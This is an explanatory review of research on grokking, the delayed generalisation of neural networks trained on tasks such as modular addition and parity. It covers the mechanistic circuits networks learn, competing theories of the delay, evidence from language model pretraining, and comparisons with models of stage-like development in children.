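In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division and got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Meanwhile, the loss on the other half went up, so the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers.

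The rise looks sudden on the team's logarithmic graph, but it took up most of the run, so the result is clearer evidence of a very long delay than of a jump.

The delay between memorising and generalising depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training examples barely changed. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together. For a few operations, the networks never did more than memorise the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

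Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. In most of their runs, each step removed 0.1% of a weight, which would halve it in about 700 steps if nothing else changed it. Weight decay isn't necessary, though, since the million-step run didn't use it.

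### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned by the time it generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was also an epoch, a full pass through the data.

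The finished network represents numbers as positions on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them as in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

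A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c is the correct answer, the remainder of a + b after division by 113.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. The answer is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 becomes the pair (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first two formulas combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is where the number 1 sits on the circle. These are the scores for all seven answers, with a second wave at k = 2 added:

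| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score from k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One wave is enough to pick out 1, but its lead is only 0.38. Adding the second wave increases the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and mostly differ elsewhere.

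With 113 numbers, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on a single wave. At frequency k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight places away scores 0.998. The network in Nanda's main run used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one eight places away scores about 1.4.

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Blocking the signals that carry the waves to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. Four more networks, trained with different seeds, learned the same method with other frequencies. These networks had clearly learned a procedure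 for adding and no longer depended on stored answers.

### Watching the circuit form

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they examined earlier checkpoints to see when it had formed. They used two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that track a circuit's formation before it is visible in the network's behaviour.

The restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the parts of the scores that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. When this loss falls, the circuit is starting to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with the key frequencies removed. Removing these frequencies does little harm to a network that has memorised its answers, but a lot of harm to one that calculates them.

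The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network keeps giving the right answers to its training examples, but relies less on memory and more on the circuit. This shift isn't visible in the ordinary losses. During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the network only then starts to do well on new sums.

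A made-up example shows how gradual changes inside a network can produce a late, sharp rise in accuracy. Suppose that on a new sum the circuit adds to the right answer's score, while the memorised part adds random noise to the scores of all 113 answers. In steps of 1, let the circuit's contribution grow from 1 to 5 while the typical size of the noise shrinks from 5 to 1. Accuracy then goes from 1% to 3%, 8%, 31% and 99%. Nearly all the gain comes in the last two steps, even though the circuit strengthens by the same amount each time.

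The changes inside the real network sped up towards the end, however. The restricted loss started falling faster when the test loss began to drop, and the weights shrank more sharply during cleanup. The team's conclusion that grokking is gradual is right about the start of the process, which comes thousands of epochs before any visible success, but less accurate about the end.

Sudden gains can also happen without memorising. Nanda's team trained a network to add five-digit numbers and gave it new sums at every step, so it had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Its loss on seen and unseen sums fell together, but in several abrupt stages as the network learned different digits of the answer. When they limited the training set to 700 sums, the long gap between fitting the examples and generalising appeared as well. Limited data seems to cause the gap, while learning the procedure can be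 abrupt with or without it.

The results with modulo 113 fit this picture. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. The long delay occurred at percentages between these. Without weight decay or another method of discouraging complicated solutions, the networks never generalised, and the excluded loss showed no sign that the circuit had started to form. Power's run without weight decay did eventually generalise, and Nanda's team suspect that instabilities in training can have a similar effect to weight decay.

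### Slow progress on a problem that looks like guesswork

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained networks on parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud's team later used. The network has to discover which of the random bits it sees matter. With 50 bits, three of which matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess that gets two of the three right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so gradual progress seems impossible.

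In most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Several results count against the idea that the networks were searching at random until they got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples, so the timing depended more on the starting weights than on chance during training. A wider network should also speed up a random search by trying more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width the extra size hardly helped.

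Barak and colleagues explain the success in learning parities by a tiny difference in how the loss pushes the weights at the start of training. Weights on the relevant bits are pushed slightly differently from the others, and training amplifies this difference. As a progress measure, they used the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew while the error was still flat. It also distinguished a network learning a parity from one trained on random labels, which had nothing to learn.

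They also analysed a simplified network in which the growth is easy to calculate. Suppose three bits matter, and each is in its own group with 100 irrelevant bits. The network adds up each group with adjustable weights and multiplies the three totals. All weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the weights on the three relevant bits, and if these all have the same value u, each grows at the rate

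du/dt = u²

so every doubling takes half of the remaining time. Approximating the sum of the irrelevant bits by a normal distribution gives these accuracies:

| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 88% | 8 | 60% |
| 94% | 16 | 85% |
| 97% | 32 | 99.8% |

Halfway through training, the important weights have doubled, but accuracy is only 0.2 percentage points above chance. The team proved that as the groups get larger, the share of training time during which this network's error is at least 49% approaches 100%. Their proof for a more ordinary network needed special starting weights and very large batches, so the theory covers fewer cases than the experiments.

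The network memorised nothing here, because it saw new examples at every step. The plateau exists because a weak version of the right solution barely affects the answers. When Barak's team used a small, fixed set of examples instead, they saw networks fit the training set first and generalise much later.

### Clocks and pizzas

The three phases in Nanda's run are visible only if you know which circuit to look for. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn addition in other ways. They call Nanda's method the clock because it adds two angles. Another method, the pizza, starts from the same circle but averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle.

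On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6. The point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the one between 2 and 4. The sum 7 + 11 also makes 6 on a clock, and its halfway point lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the network has to find the line closest to the halfway point, much like finding which slice of a pizza the point is in.

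The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores show this weakness:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. One pizza network got 33% of sums right when Zhong's team left it with a single circle, 91% with three circles, and 100% when complete.

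The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza method needs only addition and absolute values. Networks with weak attention therefore tended to learn the pizza and those with strong attention the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to mix both methods, and many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by a strict criterion, compared with about 6–12% of deeper ones.

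Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show which general rule a network has found. But networks that seem to use different rules may be carrying out the same strategy in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one.

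### Can progress measures give a warning?

Knowing that a network may learn the clock or pizza algorithm doesn't help much during training, because researchers usually need to know the finished circuit to build a progress measure. Even among clock networks, the key frequencies differ from run to run. Nanda's team suggest testing every frequency and taking the largest excluded loss, but researchers would still need to know that the network will use waves. The team acknowledge that they couldn't predict when the test loss would drop. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers chose what to measure after seeing how training ended.

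Evidence found in hindsight can still show that the circuit formed early. But a developer watching a new network would not have known which quantity to track, or how far it had to move before something happened.

More general measures might solve part of this problem. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress without an analysis of each task, though they give less information about what the network is learning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the loss began to curve much more steeply in certain directions 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised. Artificially increasing this curvature didn't make them generalise sooner, so the curvature may be a sign of the change without being enough to cause it.

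The existing measures also fail on some tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to detect whether two numbers had the same parity (both odd or both even). In the four runs they checked, test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of epochs, but the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. Barak's measure of weight movement levelled off early in training. If the circuit was forming throughout the plateau, neither measure detected it.

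Lin and Wang found that something inside the network changes while its answers on new examples are still no better than guesses. They strengthened or weakened weight decay for 500 epochs at a time, at different points in training. Early in the plateau, this sped up or delayed generalisation in no consistent way. Later, stronger weight decay reliably sped up generalisation and weaker decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. In one typical run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000, about 4,000 epochs before accuracy on new examples reached 90%.

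Researchers can't use this experiment to predict whether a network will generalise, because they learn the effect of each change only by waiting for the network to do so. The experiment also covers only a selected group of runs. Of the 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang first trained on this task, 177 reached 95% accuracy on new examples, and 105 of those had the long plateau and fast rise they wanted to study. Their results describe how these networks grok, but don't show how to tell them from the many that kept failing on new examples.

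*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is the most direct attempt to predict when an individual training run will change, and it includes a blind test with rules fixed in advance. Its forecasts of grokking rely on a mechanism the same researchers had already studied, so they don't yet show that the method would work for an unfamiliar ability. The researchers also tried an indicator that needed no labelled examples, but it failed when they retested it.

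## Why is the general rule learned so late, and does this happen in large language models?

The waves that Nanda's team found explain how a network adds, but not why it takes so long to learn, or why it learns a general rule at all once it gets every training example right. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what should shorten the delay and whether grokking depends on weight decay.

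### A rule can cost less than a list

After a network has fitted its training examples, it can still lower the loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores generally require larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. They propose that networks learn an inefficient memorising circuit quickly and an efficient general one slowly, and that weight decay then gradually shifts the network from the first to the second.

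The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, the general rule takes 1,600 units of weight however many examples there are, and each memorised answer takes one unit. Memorising then takes less weight than the rule for 1,000 examples, but more for 3,000. The critical amount of data is the point where the two are equal, here 1,600 examples.

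To test this, the team trained networks on random answers, which no rule can fit. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of examples grew. In networks that had learned the general circuit, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the number of examples.

The theory also led to two new predictions. First, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it is then trained on only a small part of its data, which the team call ungrokking. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on unseen sums did fall from 100% to nearly zero, although the training data included no new or contradictory examples. Second, the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the amount of data at which this happens, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The results for different strengths were almost identical.

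The other prediction, semi-grokking, is that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. The team did 200 runs, training on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, and at least six ended this way. One example reached 83% accuracy. This is weaker support, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely, and the team suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

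Circuit efficiency is a better explanation of why a network switches from memorizing to the general rule than of why the switch takes so long. It assumes that the general circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one, and Varma's team list the reason as an open question.

### Large weights at the start

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They trained networks with the norm fixed at different values. Above a certain norm, the training loss was close to zero, but the loss on new examples was lowest in a middle range of norms.

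A network that starts above this range can fit its training examples almost at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has shrunk its weights. If weight decay is the only thing changing the norm, then

delay ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm at which the network generalises and γ is the fraction of each weight that a step removes. If the starting norm is twice w_c and each step removes 0.1%, the delay is about 690 steps. If each step removes 0.01%, it is about 6,900.

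In a simple task where one network learned to imitate another, the delay before generalising varied inversely with weight decay, while the time needed to fit the training examples stayed the same. The researchers also produced grokking on ordinary tasks by starting with unusually large weights. On film reviews, a network with starting weights six times the normal size fitted 1,000 training examples within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalise until about step 1,000. With normal starting weights there was no delay, which may be why people rarely notice grokking outside artificial tasks.

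### Features that change late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that large starting weights matter because they delay changes in the network's features, the quantities it computes from its input on the way to an answer. In lazy training, the features stay nearly fixed and the network only learns how to combine them, while in rich training the features adapt to the task. Grokking happens when a network first fits its examples with its initial features and only later develops better ones.

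The team controlled this by multiplying the network's output by a number α. With α = 100, a weight has to move only a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit its examples while its features barely change. The delay grew when the team raised α and disappeared when they lowered it. The same adjustment worked on Nanda's transformer, and on handwritten digits without any change to the starting weights.

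In the paper's main task, the answer was the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. With 100 inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of 10,000 examples to generalise, while one that adapts its features needs on the order of 100. Between these amounts, a lazy network can fit its training examples but must change its features to do well on new ones. With far more data, it can't fit the training examples without also doing well on new ones, so there is no delay.

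Kumar's team also found a counterexample to explanations based on shrinking weights. A small network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay generalised late, even though its weight norm increased.

### When rounding stops the learning

Without weight decay, though, many networks memorise their examples and never generalise. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors can be the cause.

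Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the right one a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0. The usual formula, softmax, turns these scores into an 88% probability for the right answer, which gives a loss of 0.13. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02, even though the network has learned nothing new. After networks had fitted their training examples, most of each update did little more than scale up the scores this way.

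The scores eventually get too far apart for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. If a wrong answer is 17 points behind the right one, softmax adds about 0.00000004 to 1, a change too small for a standard 32-bit number to record. The loss becomes exactly zero, and the updates that would have strengthened the right answer disappear.

Prieto's team replaced softmax with a formula that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on tasks where they had been stuck, again while their weights grew. In another experiment, the team removed the part of each update that only rescales the existing weights. Networks then generalised without first memorising, and one reached 100% accuracy on unseen subtractions within 400 steps.

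The delay also depended on how the team represented the numbers. Normally each number has its own symbol, which makes sums easy to memorise. When each number was a random string of 14 binary digits instead, accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together. So a network can learn modular addition without the long delay.

### Is weight decay necessary?

The explanations make different predictions about how to shorten the delay and about what happens without weight decay:

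| Explanation | What should shorten the delay | Can networks grok without weight decay? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient circuits | More data or stronger weight decay | Only if something else favours efficient circuits |
| Large starting weights | Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay | Only if something else shrinks the weights |
| Late change of features | A smaller output scale or better starting features | Yes |
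| Scaling and rounding | Removing updates that only rescale the weights | Yes, unless rounding errors stop the learning |

Networks that generalise while their weights grow are a serious problem for Liu's explanation but less of one for Varma's, because a network can produce higher scores per unit of weight even as its total weight increases. Varma's team accept that their theory doesn't fully explain what happens without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), generalisation tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay, which suggests that weight decay speeds up a process that can happen without it.

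The delay may also have more than one cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. Even when the model has learned the true pattern at nearly the right strength, what remains from fitting irrelevant details can keep its accuracy on new examples low.

More recent work has tried to measure the role of the weight norm. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the following law for training with weight decay:

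delay ∝ log(V_mem / V_gen) / (learning rate × weight decay)

where V_mem is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised its examples, and V_gen is the same sum after it generalises. In their experiments, V_mem was between 7.5 and 28.5 times V_gen. Because of the logarithm, this nearly fourfold range changes the predicted delay by a factor of only 1.7. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with the learning rate and weight decay much as the law predicts. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average.

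The paper also argues that there can be no delay unless the memorising solution has larger weights than the general one. A later experiment by some of the same researchers is hard to reconcile with this. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled a network's weights after every step so that the norm never changed. The network still memorised first and generalised later at every norm where they held it, so it can't have been waiting for its weights to shrink. (The proof doesn't cover training with this rescaling.)

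The norm still had a large effect on timing. Holding it 10% above the value at which networks normally generalise roughly doubled the delay. In 2025, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* had called the norm's causal role unclear. This result is good evidence that the norm affects the delay in modular addition. But the effect changed in a transformer with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales signals inside a network and so makes the overall size of the weights less important.

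*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions, from 0 if it all lies along one direction to 1 if it is perfectly even. In all ten runs, the entropy fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised. When the researchers mixed the network's internal representations to prevent this fall, grokking was delayed by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the weight norm on its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 steps.

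This shows that the norm isn't the whole explanation, but mixing the representations could also delay learning by disrupting the network in other ways. Spectral entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so a fall doesn't guarantee generalisation.

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews the competing theories, finds no unified explanation, and suggests that the theories may describe the same process at different levels. That seems plausible for several of them, since large starting weights, a large output scale and growing scores all let a network reduce its training loss without finding better features. But it doesn't justify the stronger claim that shrinking weights are necessary.

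### Models that read most text once

These networks were trained on the same small set of examples many times. Language models see most of their training text only about once, so the loss on each new batch measures how well they predict unseen text. Their average training loss therefore can't show the gap seen in grokking, where training loss falls close to its minimum while the loss on similar new examples stays high.

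Varma's team also give a reason to expect less abrupt changes in language models. In modular addition, some circuits are quick to learn but inefficient and others are slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Predicting text uses many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably vary widely in how quickly they are learned and how efficient they are.

Particular skills could still show a delay between memorisation and generalisation. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for one in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and a specialised scientific subject. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions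 and then tested it on benchmark questions.

In each subject, performance began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised many of the training texts. The delay was longer for mathematics and code. Li's team then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them, and the questions by when it began to get them consistently right. They matched groups of texts and questions with similar content. In the mathematics groups they plotted, accuracy rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. The team call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups.

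They also looked at what changed inside the model, OLMoE, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After the model had memorised a set of texts, the paths that different texts took through the experts became more similar. The early layers changed most, while in the last layer the choice of experts became more varied. The similarity of the paths tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, while training loss did not. But this comparison used at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

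### Is this really grokking?

Zhao warns against calling every late improvement "grokking", and OLMoE's results don't clearly qualify. Li's team acknowledge that a text can count as memorised before the model has seen it, if similar texts have taught the model to predict it well. In the addition experiments, predicting unseen examples well would count as generalisation. Answering the benchmark questions is also a different task from predicting the next token, and a delay may mean only that the questions are harder.

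The team grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, which also makes the rises look sudden. For example, the model got every question in the sixth-checkpoint group wrong at the fifth checkpoint and right at the sixth, so its accuracy on that group had to jump from 0% to 100%, even if its overall accuracy rose gradually. The grouping doesn't affect the delays in whole subjects, but ten checkpoints are too few to show how sudden those improvements were.

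In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add that the instruction training makes it unclear how much of the effect came from pretraining. To run a test closer to the original experiments, they trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the checkpoints on BLiMP, the grammar test that Chen's team had used with BERT.

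For each pair of sentences, the team picked out the phrase that shows the grammatical difference, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others, depending on the type of grammar and the random seed. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such long delays.

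To check that all-or-nothing scoring hadn't produced the improvement, the team also used a continuous score:

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

For most types of grammar, the margin generally rose over the same period as accuracy, while the average training loss fell smoothly. This is evidence that grammar really did improve at particular times. It is weaker evidence about the delay, which is the gap between when two groups pass an accuracy threshold. If both groups gain one percentage point every 100 steps and one starts five points ahead, they will pass 80% accuracy 500 steps apart, even though neither improves suddenly.

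A simpler explanation for the head start is that phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which models learn earlier. The random divisions didn't control for this. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a model could have passed the threshold before seeing some of the phrases. The models had probably seen the same grammatical rules with other words, so the unexposed pairs weren't a reliable test of whether the models had learned a new rule.

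The team also considered only the six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences that met their conditions, which included a rise in accuracy within the 2,000 steps. They then dropped one of the six because it showed no delay. A delay in five of six sets is a fairly consistent result, but we can't infer from it how common such delays are in grammar, let alone in other skills.

Longer training doesn't always lead to generalisation either. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with about 1,500 parameters solved all four, but one with 10.6 million solved none, even after 1.5 million training steps.

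Theories of grokking suggest why. The 196 training examples may be below the critical amount for such a large model. Weight decay was also extremely slow. With the settings listed for the large model, each step removed at most 0.0001% of a weight, compared with 0.1% in most of Power's runs. At that rate, 1.5 million steps would shrink the weights no more than about 1,500 steps in those runs. The small model's success was also limited, because it got every addition wrong when at least one number was between 10 and 19.

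## Do networks pass through stages as children do?

Psychologists were using neural networks to study sudden gains in understanding decades before anyone reported grokking, because children seem to make such gains. Jean Piaget argued that children's thinking develops in stages, each with its own logic. In one of his best-known tests, the experimenter takes two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage, and asks whether they still weigh the same. The psychologist Han van der Maas explains in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems* that younger children say the longer piece is heavier, while children at the next stage know that the weight hasn't changed.

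In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists modelled the mind with small neural networks. They argued that many tiny changes in a network's connection weights could look like a move from one stage to the next. If they were right, a child could pass through stages while learning only gradually.

### Four rules for a balance scale

The main test case was another of Piaget's tasks. A child sees a beam with one or more identical weights on each side, at some distance from the pivot, and has to say which side would go down if the beam could move. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Siegler found that children progress through four rules (Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, 1994, *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*).

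Suppose there are three weights on the left, two pegs from the pivot, and two weights on the right, four pegs from it. The turning force on each side is the number of weights times their distance from the pivot. That is 3 × 2 = 6 on the left and 2 × 4 = 8 on the right, so the right side goes down. The table gives each rule's answer to this problem and to an easier one, in which each side has three weights and the distances are unchanged.

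| Rule | Three weights against three | Three weights against two |
|---|---|---|
| I: compare the weights only | Balance (wrong) | Left goes down (wrong) |
| II: use distance only if the weights are equal | Right goes down (correct) | Left goes down (wrong) |
| III: use both, but get confused if they conflict | Right goes down (correct) | A guess |
| IV: multiply weight by distance | Right goes down (correct) | Right goes down (correct) |

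James McClelland's 1989 network, from *Parallel distributed processing*, contains none of these rules. Its 20 inputs represent the number of weights on each side, from one to five, and their distance from the center, from one to five pegs. The weight inputs feed two hidden units, the distance inputs feed two others, and all four hidden units feed two output units, one for each side. A left output above 2/3 means that the left side goes down, one below 1/3 means that the right side goes down, and anything in between means that the beam balances.

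McClelland trained the network mostly on problems with equal distances because he assumed that children often compare different numbers of objects but seldom vary their distance from a pivot. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) later did this by adding nine extra copies of every equal-distance problem to the 625 possible problems, so the distances were equal in 71% of the examples.

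The network learned to use weight before distance. Shultz and colleagues report that it progressed through the first three rules, but then shifted back and forth between the third and fourth without settling on either.

Gradual learning can look like a new rule partly because of how the network's outputs are converted into answers. Suppose a problem has equal weights but a greater distance on the left, and the left output rises from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.70 as the connections for distance get stronger. The first two values give the answer "balance", as Rule I does, and the third gives "left goes down", as Rule II does. The output rises by the same amount at each step, but the answer changes only at the second.

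This account also predicts that the change will come earlier on problems where the two sides differ more. Children do find problems easier when the difference between the turning forces is larger. Strict rules are hard to reconcile with this, because they give the same answer whether one side is slightly or much further out.

### Fast change or a true jump?

A fast change and a true jump can look the same on a graph. Van der Maas and Peter Molenaar used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that jump when conditions change smoothly, to tell them apart. If the outside conditions stop changing halfway through the change, a system that is merely changing fast will stay at the halfway point, but one that is jumping will carry on to a stable state. For example, a business card that you squeeze from both ends bends to one side or the other, and you can't make it rest in the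 middle.

Nobody can freeze a child's development, so researchers look for indirect signs, called catastrophe flags. Scores should be bimodal, with few or none between the two clusters. Answers should sometimes change abruptly when the problem changes only a little. There should also be hysteresis, which means that the learner switches one way at one point and back again at another. (A further flag, divergence, would have the clusters move further apart as some other condition changes.)

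In 1996, Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar applied such tests to McClelland's network and found no evidence of a transition between stages. They concluded that networks of this kind couldn't reproduce the results of similar tests on children.

The most detailed data on children come from Jansen and van der Maas's (2001) study of 314 children aged 6 to 10, which Schapiro and McClelland reanalysed. In one part, the children answered nine problems in a row with equal weights on both sides. The difference in distance rose from one peg to five and then fell back to one. About a third of the children got every problem wrong, as Rule I predicts, and another third got them all right, as Rule II predicts.

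Some children started to answer correctly as the difference grew and then stayed correct to the end, a pattern the researchers called a sudden jump. Others showed hysteresis, meaning they went back to answering "balance" as the difference shrank, but at a smaller difference than the one at which they had first answered correctly. Children who simply notice large differences and miss small ones should switch at the same difference in both directions, so switching that way isn't a sign of a true jump.

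Schapiro and McClelland gave the same problems, with differences of up to four pegs, to the 1989 network at many points in its training:

| Pattern | Children | 1989 network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Same switching point both ways | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The old network's scores on other problems did fall into two clusters, but it couldn't show a sudden jump or hysteresis because nothing in it changed during the test. For the extended network, Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and a form of attention. After each answer, the network adjusted how strongly it responded to weight and to distance, in the direction that would make its answer more definite. For example, outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 count as "left goes down", so the network adjusted itself to bring them closer to 1 and 0. With these changes,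 it showed every flag that the children had shown. (Neither showed divergence.)

This is good evidence that the flags don't prove a true jump, since they appeared in a network whose sensitivity to distance changes gradually. It is weaker evidence that all the children were learning gradually. Schapiro and McClelland point out that only 11 of the 314 children made a sudden jump at a difference of four or five pegs. But only 26 children made a sudden jump at all, and the network never made one at a difference of four, the largest it was given.

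The children also took a short test before and after these problems, on which a child using Rule I would score one and a child using Rule II would score four. Twenty of 298 children (7%) went straight from one to four. The extended network did so in 7 of 1,680 test sessions (0.4%). Most of the children who improved from a score of one reached a score in between, so the data suggest that many children learn gradually and a few perhaps discover a rule.

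Van der Maas also calls it debatable whether his research proved Piaget's stage theory. Scores can form two clusters even when change is continuous, if it happens so fast that researchers mostly test children before or after it. He has looked for such clusters many times in children's arithmetic and never found convincing ones.

### Networks that grow

McClelland's network has a fixed structure, and only the strengths of its connections change. Shultz and colleagues thought that Piaget's stages required changes in structure too, so they used cascade-correlation, a method in which networks add units as they learn.

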